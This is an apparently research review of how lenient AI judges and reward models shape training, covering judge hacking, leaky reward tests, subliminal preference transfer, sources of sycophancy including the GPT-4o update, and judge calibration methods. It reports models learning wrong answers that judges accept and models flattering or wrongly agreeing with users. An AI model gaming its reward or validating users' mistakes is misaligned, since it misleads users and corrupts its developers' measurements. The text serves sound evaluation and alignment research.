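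Yue and Vance found that the effect of rewarding an answer's form carries over easily to new questions. They built a grader that accepted most wrong answers of at least five words. About two thirds of its effect on training questions carried over to new ones, compared with 9% when a judge accepted particular wrong answers.

Abstention differs from sycophancy because users in these experiments expressed no beliefs that the model could endorse and showed no work that it could praise. The experiment with long answers is a closer parallel to sycophancy. A model can add agreement and praise to answers on almost any subject, so leniency towards them might spread in the same way, though Yue and Vance did not test this.

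A judge's error rate can also rise during training even if the judge doesn't change, because the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with judges that did not see the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller model, the share of new answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Measuring the judge's leniency only on the untrained model's answers would have greatly underestimated how many wrong answers it later accepted.

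A stronger, 7-billion-parameter judge limited this effect but did not improve the smaller model's accuracy. The judge may not explain the lack of improvement, because training with the correct answers produced no clear gain for this model either. Training with the correct answers did raise the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but none of the judges clearly improved it.

High scores from the judge used in training are weak evidence that a model has improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models came close to the maximum reward whether or not their training judges reasoned before scoring. When a stronger judge scored the models, only those trained by reasoning judges had kept improving. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared two sets of tests used to reward a model's code, one of which let some faulty programs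 pass. Rewards were 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests, which the paper attributes to inflated measurement rather than better programming.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

Developers more often choose between judges than adjust one judge's threshold. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 paper on training with rubrics, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately with each of five judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. Training on the average of two judges' scores gave 0.307, between the results from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338).

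Training with some judges made the model's answers much longer. In a test that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of answers from the model trained with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached the limit, compared with 4% from the untrained model. The trained model scored 0.208, lower than the untrained model's 0.266.

*QUBRIC* (2026) found less difference between judges. Policies trained with three different judges, including a 32-billion-parameter model and a much larger one, were of comparable quality. But the judge from Anthropic's Sonnet series rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of strictness, because judges also differ in how they use the scale and which answers they prefer.

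Zhang and colleagues came closer by keeping the same judge and changing how it reported its judgments. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They measured how often answers to the same prompt received equal rewards, because GRPO cannot learn which of two tied answers is better. For example, if six of eight answers earn 0.8 and the others earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The group still provides some signal, unlike one in which all eight answers earn the same reward.

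Training on ratings from 0 to 10 usually produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts, as expected from the ratings' fewer ties. Ratings led to higher average scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when checked against the majority verdict of three stronger models, but their finer distinctions between answers may have compensated.

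Two other changes made the smaller judge more lenient, but only one consistently improved the models trained on its feedback. When the judge graded all the criteria in one call instead of separately, it accepted more unmet criteria as well as more met ones, and the trained models did better in only three of eight comparisons. When it gave its verdict before its explanation instead of after, the trained models did better in all eight.

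Ties may explain part of the difference, because judging all the criteria together increased the share of groups in which every answer earned the same reward. Giving the verdict first did not consistently change the number of ties, but it made the explanations agree better with the verdicts. Many of the differences in performance were small compared with the variation between runs, and another language model provided the final scores. Still, a developer could not have told whether a change would help just from knowing that it made the judge more lenient.

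### Preferences passed on through scores alone

In the experiments so far, the model could learn from a visible feature, such as the topic of a question or the length of an answer. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a judge could pass on a preference through answers with no visible connection to it.

The models being trained had 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for a particular animal, such as elephants, through instructions or fine-tuning. The reward was the likelihood the judge assigned to a list, not a grade against a rubric, and GRPO compared eight lists at a time. The model being trained never saw the judge's instructions or any text from the judge.

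Because training changes a model in many unrelated ways, Kim and Choi ran the experiments in pairs. Both runs had the same starting weights and prompts, but one judge preferred elephants and the other, say, tigers. They measured each model's preference $B$ as the log-likelihood of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" in a set of test sentences. The transfer after training was half the difference between the two changes in preference:

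$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

If the preference for elephants rises by 0.10 with the elephant judge and 0.03 with the tiger judge, $S$ is 0.035. This means the likelihood of "elephant" relative to "tiger" is only about 7% higher in the first model than in the second. Most of the effects Kim and Choi detected were about this size or smaller.

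They tested 46 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, with 8 to 28 pairs of runs for each. Transfer was statistically significant in 17 combinations at a false discovery rate of 5%. In six of those 17, the models had written only numbers. Judges with different animal preferences tended to favour slightly different letters or number sizes, and rewarding those patterns also changed the model's preference between the animals.

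A further experiment supports the claim that the scores caused the change. In two combinations, Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. When they trained on the average alone, the transfer disappeared, although the models changed as much overall as before. Replacing the eight scores in each group with their ranks made no detectable difference in the same two combinations. The models therefore seem to pick up the preference from how a judge ranks the answers, which the judge's general severity does not affect.

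The effect depended on a close match between judge and model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations where the judge came from a different model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, some of which came from the same family as the model. Many developers use a larger judge from another family, so this kind of transfer may matter less in ordinary training. The model's own answers also rarely changed when sampled: its choices between the two animals shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested, and these shifts could have arisen by chance given the number of tests.

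Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, using 40 pairs of runs for each of twelve combinations. Six combinations showed clear transfer at the end of training, but in two of those six the model moved away from the judge's preference. The models also chose between descriptions of their own manner, and these choices shifted toward the judge's preference in three combinations, by at most one percentage point.

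## Evidence on whether lenient feedback makes models sycophantic

Researchers have shown that reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user on a large minority of prompts, and they have some evidence that training on these grades makes a model agree more often. Both findings fit the idea that lenient feedback makes models sycophantic. If that idea is right, the effect should also grow as graders become generally more lenient, but apparently nobody has tested this.

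### What people prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful answers.

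This result could partly reflect agreement with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. An AI grader picked out the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid, and rated how far each answer agreed, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

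| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when a factual claim was valid | Gap when a moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was at least partly right. But if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can predict the choices well by favoring agreement, and it may then also favor agreement with users who are wrong.

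The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers to their own questions, clearly favoured validation. The annotators for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values, slightly disfavoured it. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone with a misconception tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. But the support is weak because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the instructions given to raters. On contested claims about the nature of AI, the gaps for Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were nearly the same (12.1 and 11.1).

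Similarly, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who received flattery rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

People seem to judge answers better when they aren't part of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a misconception stated by someone else and two answers, one that persuasively endorsed it and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Independent raters may therefore have less reason to favour answers that agree with the user, but they can still miss that an answer is wrong.

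Together, these studies show that human preference data can reward agreement with the user. How much the data reward agreement when the user is wrong depends heavily on who the raters are.

### How firmly people hold their preferences

Flattery could influence raters more if they have no strong preference between two answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, a psychology method in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice. Fifty online annotators picked the better of two AI answers, then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one.

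The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One annotator had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment suggests that many of the annotators' choices rest on weak preferences, and that a written justification is poor evidence of a strong one. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation platforms record the original choice and don't swap the answers afterwards. It also didn't test whether annotators prefer flattery.

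Wu also trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some labels. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu had to reverse about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one to halve the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing labels on close pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number on clear ones.

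These reversals had nothing to do with flattery. But if flattery mainly affects close choices, it could distort a reward model more than the number of affected labels suggests, and a developer who checked only pair accuracy might not notice.

### What reward models and AI judges prefer

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias directly in public reward models. They took factual questions and had a user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge a right one with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and the reward models scored all 128. The answers that agreed averaged a higher score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model and similar across reward models of different designs.

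The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions were too common to dismiss. The percentage counts prompts and does not measure how far apart the scores were. A model trained on these rewards could become less sycophantic overall and still learn to agree with certain kinds of mistake.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. Sycophantic answers scored higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers scored higher 45% of the time.

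Both comparisons put the corrections at a disadvantage. The researchers selected each sycophantic answer from 4,096 drafts using another preference model's scores, but did not select the corrections this way. The bare corrections also gave no details. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects how polished and informative the answers were.

There is less direct evidence about AI judges. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers and then questioned them about their choice. When Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. When Wu named their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model (excluding two of the 15 because of a flaw in the test) switched 91.4% of the time.

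These models were sycophantic towards the person questioning them, which is different from rewarding sycophancy in another model's answers. A judge used in training normally reads a prompt and an answer and gives its verdict without anyone arguing back. The result would matter more if the judge responded to a user's insistence in the prompt as though it were directed at the judge, but Wu did not test that.

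### From biased scores to changed behaviour

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's bias predicts the results of best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Suppose half of the model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction. The best of N is a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the probability of agreement is

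$$1 - 0.5^N$$

The probability of agreement is 94% when N is 4. It falls to 6% if every correction scores higher instead. Real scores overlap, so the change is more gradual.

As predicted, increasing N made the selected answer more likely to agree on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others. The researchers had measured the bias on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over from one model to another.

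Best-of-N selection doesn't change the model, so this shows what a biased reward selects, not what a model learns from it. Shapira and colleagues did find that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. But they compared the two versions on all the prompts together, so their comparison doesn't show whether sycophancy rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as their covariance theorem would suggest.

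Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat these attribution mistakes and to adjust its feedback to whether the user liked the work.

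Selecting answers with a less biased grader led to less sycophancy. The researchers made this grader by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the preference model scored. When the original preference model chose among 4,096 answers about each of the hardest misconceptions, all written by a model instructed to be sycophantic, it selected a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. A perfect grader would have done so only about 25% of the time.

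### Training on rubrics that reward validation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to testing how a judge's leniency towards agreement affects the model it trains. They started with 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that AI models had expressed in real conversations, and chose 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each of the 20, from instructions that did not mention sycophancy.

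Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value had a second rubric that prioritised its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each of the 40 rubrics, using GRPO for 1,000 steps, and another copy with a neutral judge. They tested every model on messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement.

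| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised its opposite | 36.93% |

The difference of 2.95 points between the top and bottom rows means the odds of inappropriate agreement were about 13% higher. For all 20 values, the model trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. If each comparison had been a coin toss, that would happen about once in a million. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended.

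The effect may be much weaker for ordinary rubrics, because the researchers had looked for values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were positive and others negative. The experiment also used only one small model.

The AI grader that measured the agreement is another concern. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers, and a panel of experts on 93% of another 99. If its errors were equally common for both models, they would shrink the measured difference but not create one. For example, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true difference of 3.5 points would appear as about 3.

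Training might change how often the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of answers are acceptable, and training makes their tone gentler without making them more sycophantic. If the gentler tone raised the grader's false positive rate from 5% to 10%, the measured sycophancy rate would rise by 3 percentage points. The grader's 92% agreement with people is too low to rule this out, although it would be surprising if this happened with all 20 values.

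A judge that rewards a kind tone may, as a side effect, train a model to agree with mistaken users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models trained to sound warm with the original models. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher when users stated a false belief. It was also 6.8 points higher on the questions without those statements, so sycophancy explains only part of the increase. The experiment did not involve a judge, so it supports the claim about judges only indirectly.

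The rubric experiment shows that the instructions given to a judge can make the trained model slightly more sycophantic. It is weak evidence about the effect of general leniency, because the rubrics changed which answers the judge favoured, not just how high its scores were. No study appears to vary only a judge's leniency and then measure sycophancy in the trained model. Yue and Vance varied leniency in their abstention experiments, but the users in those experiments expressed no beliefs for the model to agree with.

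A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same judge, but adjust the judge's scores differently for each copy. One copy would receive an extra point for every answer, and another only for answers that agreed with a mistaken user. In theory, the first adjustment should have no effect unless scores reach the top of the scale or training uses a fixed cutoff score.

### The GPT-4o update

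The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

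The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had similarly attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

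Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. If the main reward scores a correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points above the correction, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score once user ratings have more than a third of the total weight.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Their approval is weak evidence of quality, because a preference for flattery would influence them in the same way as the users whose ratings had helped train the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

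The case suggests, but doesn't prove, that user feedback can make a deployed model more sycophantic. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data. The published accounts don't compare versions of the model trained with and without the user ratings. The ratings also came from people, so the case isn't evidence about AI judges.

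### Sycophancy from other sources

Models are often sycophantic before they receive any feedback, which is the main argument against blaming feedback for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, these models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The table shows their sycophancy scores before and after preference training.

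| Type of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user in social situations | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Scores rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average rise across all nine was only 0.3 points. Earlier training stages often changed scores more. In Tülu 3, for example, the score for social validation rose from 47.5% in the base model to 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

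OLMo 3's score for sharing the user's opinion rose by another 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which came after preference training.

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each model's internal activity when it was given the answer that agreed with a user and when it was given the opposite answer, and used the average difference as a marker of sycophancy. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training activated this marker to a similar degree. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets came from that stage.

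The marker may partly reflect tone as well as sycophancy, because examples with high scores often contained cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". Even so, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones in all three models. The preference data seemed to favour sycophancy, but training on them didn't consistently increase it.

These results make it unlikely that preference training was the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but they don't rule out a role for feedback. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models may have copied habits that began with human ratings. The preference stage also used fixed pairs of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model keeps writing new answers and can move further towards whatever the judge rewards.

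Some of what researchers call sycophancy may come from models giving too much weight to whatever claims they are shown, rather than from trying to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also change their answers to fit claims from other sources, especially sources that seem reliable. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the other source more often. A preference for flattery among graders wouldn't easily explain that result.

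Information about the user can also increase agreement without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two kinds of rubric in their training experiment. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But a developer who saw a model become more sycophantic after an update could wrongly blame its training when the cause was a new memory feature.

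### Whether AI feedback would be less sycophantic

AI feedback could avoid annotators' biases, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. An AI judge has no feelings to flatter and didn't write the prompt, so it lacks two of the likely reasons people favour agreement. It may also recognise misconceptions that a crowd worker would miss.

Developers can also change an AI judge's instructions more easily than they can change people's tastes. The preference model that became less sycophantic after a request for truthfulness is an example, although it had learned partly from human choices. But the rubrics Claude Opus wrote show that a developer who asks for supportiveness may get a judge that penalises disagreement.

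AI judges can also inherit human biases, because most were trained on feedback themselves. Tülu 3 offers a partial test, since its preference data included ratings by GPT-4o. After preference training, the model agreed with users' opinions more often but was less likely to give up a correct answer. These mixed results don't clearly favor AI feedback, and there was no version trained on human ratings to compare the model with.

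It therefore remains untested whether AI feedback leads to less sycophancy than human feedback. A fair comparison would collect ratings of the same answers from people and from an AI judge, train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, and have independent people assess the results.

### How well sycophancy scores match human judgment

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found no method that explicitly measured how people perceived the models' behaviour. Only one study in their sample used human raters, who assessed the model's general performance. They recommend calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have asked people how they perceive it.

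*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models, each on about 1.36 million combinations of 275 personas and 4,950 prompts. Human evaluation would have been too expensive, so a program classified the answers as agreeing, disagreeing or partly agreeing by searching for keywords and patterns. The paper compares a sample of these labels with human annotations. This comparison can show whether the program detects agreement, but most of the prompts express opinions, and agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily sycophantic.

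The checks by Bhattacharjee and colleagues went further, because people judged whether the agreement was appropriate. But those people were researchers and experts, and a user might see the same answer differently. For example, someone who has just described a bereavement may find an answer kind even if an expert would label it unwarranted validation.

AI companies also use AI judges to measure their own models' sycophancy. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 simulated sessions for each model. One model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour, while another acts as the judge and scores the responses on about 30 qualities. If the judge is lenient towards polite agreement, it will underestimate sycophancy. Comparisons between two versions of a model will still be fair if the judge is equally lenient towards both, but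 they can mislead if the newer version flatters people in a way the judge is less likely to notice.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tracking both is useful because a model could get an excellent sycophancy score by finding fault with everything. But the scores can't establish where honest criticism becomes needless discouragement, so people would have to rate the same conversations to find out.

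## Tests of ways to calibrate a judge

Developers can also correct a judge with human ratings. They have people mark a sample of the work, measure how far the judge's marks are from theirs, and adjust the judge's other marks accordingly. Researchers have tested several versions of this method, but they have usually checked only the corrected scores, without training a model on them.

### Removing a constant offset

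The simplest correction is to subtract the judge's average error on a set of anchor works. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays in an exploratory analysis, planned after the main results were known. For each judge, Sunkavalli estimated a correction from up to 100 human-scored essays, applied it to 400 others, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the judges, on the 1,000-point scale.

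| Correction | Anchor essays | Error on other essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Subtract the mean error | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the mean error | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the mean error | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Linear equating adjusts the spread of a judge's scores as well as their average. Equipercentile equating replaces each score with the human score of the same rank, so a judge's median becomes the human median. The results of linear equating and subtracting the mean were too close to show which is better.

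More anchors would probably not help much. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlation with them averaged about 0.52. Even the best straight-line conversion would then leave an error of

$$180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.52^2} \approx 154$$

Linear equating had already reached that limit. Giving every essay the average human score would leave an error of 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than this, and the corrected ones did only modestly better. Some of the remaining error must come from the human scores.

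Equipercentile equating gives a judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, and at a correlation of 0.52 this alone would leave an error of about 176. This is a simpler explanation for the method's poor result than overfitting, the cause Sunkavalli gives.

The same problem affects a common recommendation. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32 human-scored conversations and advises developers to run every new judge on it, then convert the judge's scores with

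$$s' = \mu_h + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_j}(s - \mu_j)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on the anchors, for the humans ($h$) and the judge ($j$). This makes different judges' scores comparable and leaves their correlation with human scores unchanged. But scores can have a human-looking distribution and still be wrong for individual works. At a correlation of 0.5, the converted scores are no closer to the human ones than a constant guess.

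A correction can be more elaborate when there are more anchors (items that humans have also rated). *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that a line fitted to fewer than about 40 anchors did not reliably help, and that showing the judge the same anchors as examples worked better. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one based on a neural network. With 100 anchors, both had similar errors on individual items, but the linear one reproduced the distribution of scores better. With 1,500, the flexible one did better on every measure.

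When essays are graded against a pass mark, removing a judge's offset reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Correcting Nova Lite with an offset estimated from 100 anchors cut its wrongful fails from 56% of Sunkavalli's essays to 10%, but raised its wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Total errors fell by more than half, but about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

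Anchors work better for comparing averages over time. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 each its own offset, estimated from 100 anchors, reduced the 133-point gap between them to about zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

A developer first has to notice that the judge has changed. Sunkavalli's monitor has the old and new versions score the same 20 essays, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. It would detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, would take about 100 essays. The test needs few essays because it compares the two versions' scores on each essay, and it doesn't require human scores. Monitoring weighted kappa was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it would detect the 133-point change 77% of the time, and it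 wouldn't show whether scores had risen or fallen.

None of these adjustments to total scores reduces halo. To reduce it, Sunkavalli had six cheap judges mark 125 essays again, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. The median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. This method takes five calls per essay instead of one, and less correlated marks are not necessarily more accurate.

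### Vetoes and regression for pass-or-fail judges

Jain and colleagues tried to correct the 14 judges that accepted most invalid feedback on students' programs, so that they could estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models with human labels. A majority vote of all 14 judges did little better, with a largest error of 14.8 points, partly because nearly 10% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

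A minority veto did better. It rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, and its largest error was 2.8 points. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the same human labels, so the veto might do less well on new models.

The veto estimates the overall share of valid feedback much more accurately than it judges individual pieces of feedback. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of invalid feedback. When 92.5% of feedback is valid, it wrongly rejects about 4% of all feedback and wrongly accepts about 5%, so the errors nearly cancel in the estimate. If only half the feedback were valid, the estimate would be 82% at the same error rates.

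Jain and colleagues' other remedy uses human labels to estimate each judge's error rates. The share of a model's feedback that a judge accepts depends on the share that is valid and on the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns (one valid share per model and two rates per judge). They fit the unknowns to the observed rates, with a penalty for departing from values known from human labels.

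Without human labels, the regression largely reproduced the judges' overestimates and had an error of 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made it as good as the best vote, and labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points. The comparison with the veto slightly favors the regression. Fitting on five models left only one to test, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six.

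The regression also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model. That is doubtful, because the judges in Cai and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with plausible explanations. The regression would probably overrate a model that was unusually good at giving plausible explanations for its wrong answers.

### Correcting an average

Many developers only want to know what share of a set of answers is correct, and they have one judge's verdicts on thousands of answers and human labels for a few hundred. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining the verdicts and labels.

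The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to correct for imperfect tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates. If the judge passes a share $R$ of the answers, the estimated share that is correct is

$$\hat p = \frac{R + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it passes 85.5% of them, and the formula recovers the true share of correct answers, 50% (0.105/0.21). But because the denominator is small, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. If the true-negative rate had been measured from the human labels as 30% instead of 25%, the estimate would have been about 60%.

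Prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the error rates, measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest. If the judge passes 171 of 200 labelled answers and people pass 100, the correction is 35.5 percentage points. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are poor predictors of the human ones.

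Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Their formulas also show how much a judge adds to the human labels. The table uses them to give the standard error of the estimated share of correct answers, in percentage points, for a case with 200 labelled answers, 10,000 unlabelled ones and half of all answers correct.

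| Method | Lenient judge (accepts 96% of correct answers, rejects 25% of wrong ones) | Accurate judge (90% and 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 3.4 | 2.2 |

With the lenient judge, 10,000 extra verdicts add almost nothing, and two of the three methods do worse than using the labelled answers alone. A correction can remove a judge's bias from an average but can't supply information the verdicts lack. The labelled answers must also be a random sample of the answers under test, so a developer can't safely reuse labels from an earlier version of the policy.

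### Errors that depend on the kind of answer

A judge that prefers long answers needs a correction that depends on length. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, which adjusts a judge's confidence in comparisons of two answers. If a judge gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being better, but people prefer it in only 60% of such cases, CaLLM lowers the judge's confidence towards 60%.

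It tries to do this for many overlapping groups of comparisons at once, a goal known as multicalibration. For every group $g$ and every range $I$ of the judge's confidence $f$, it aims for

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,\right] \approx 0$$

where $Y$ is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Developers don't have to list the groups. CaLLM represents each pair of answers as a list of numbers, taken from a language model, and searches it for patterns that accompany the judge's errors. Its guarantee covers only errors that leave a trace in those numbers, and it weakens for rare groups.

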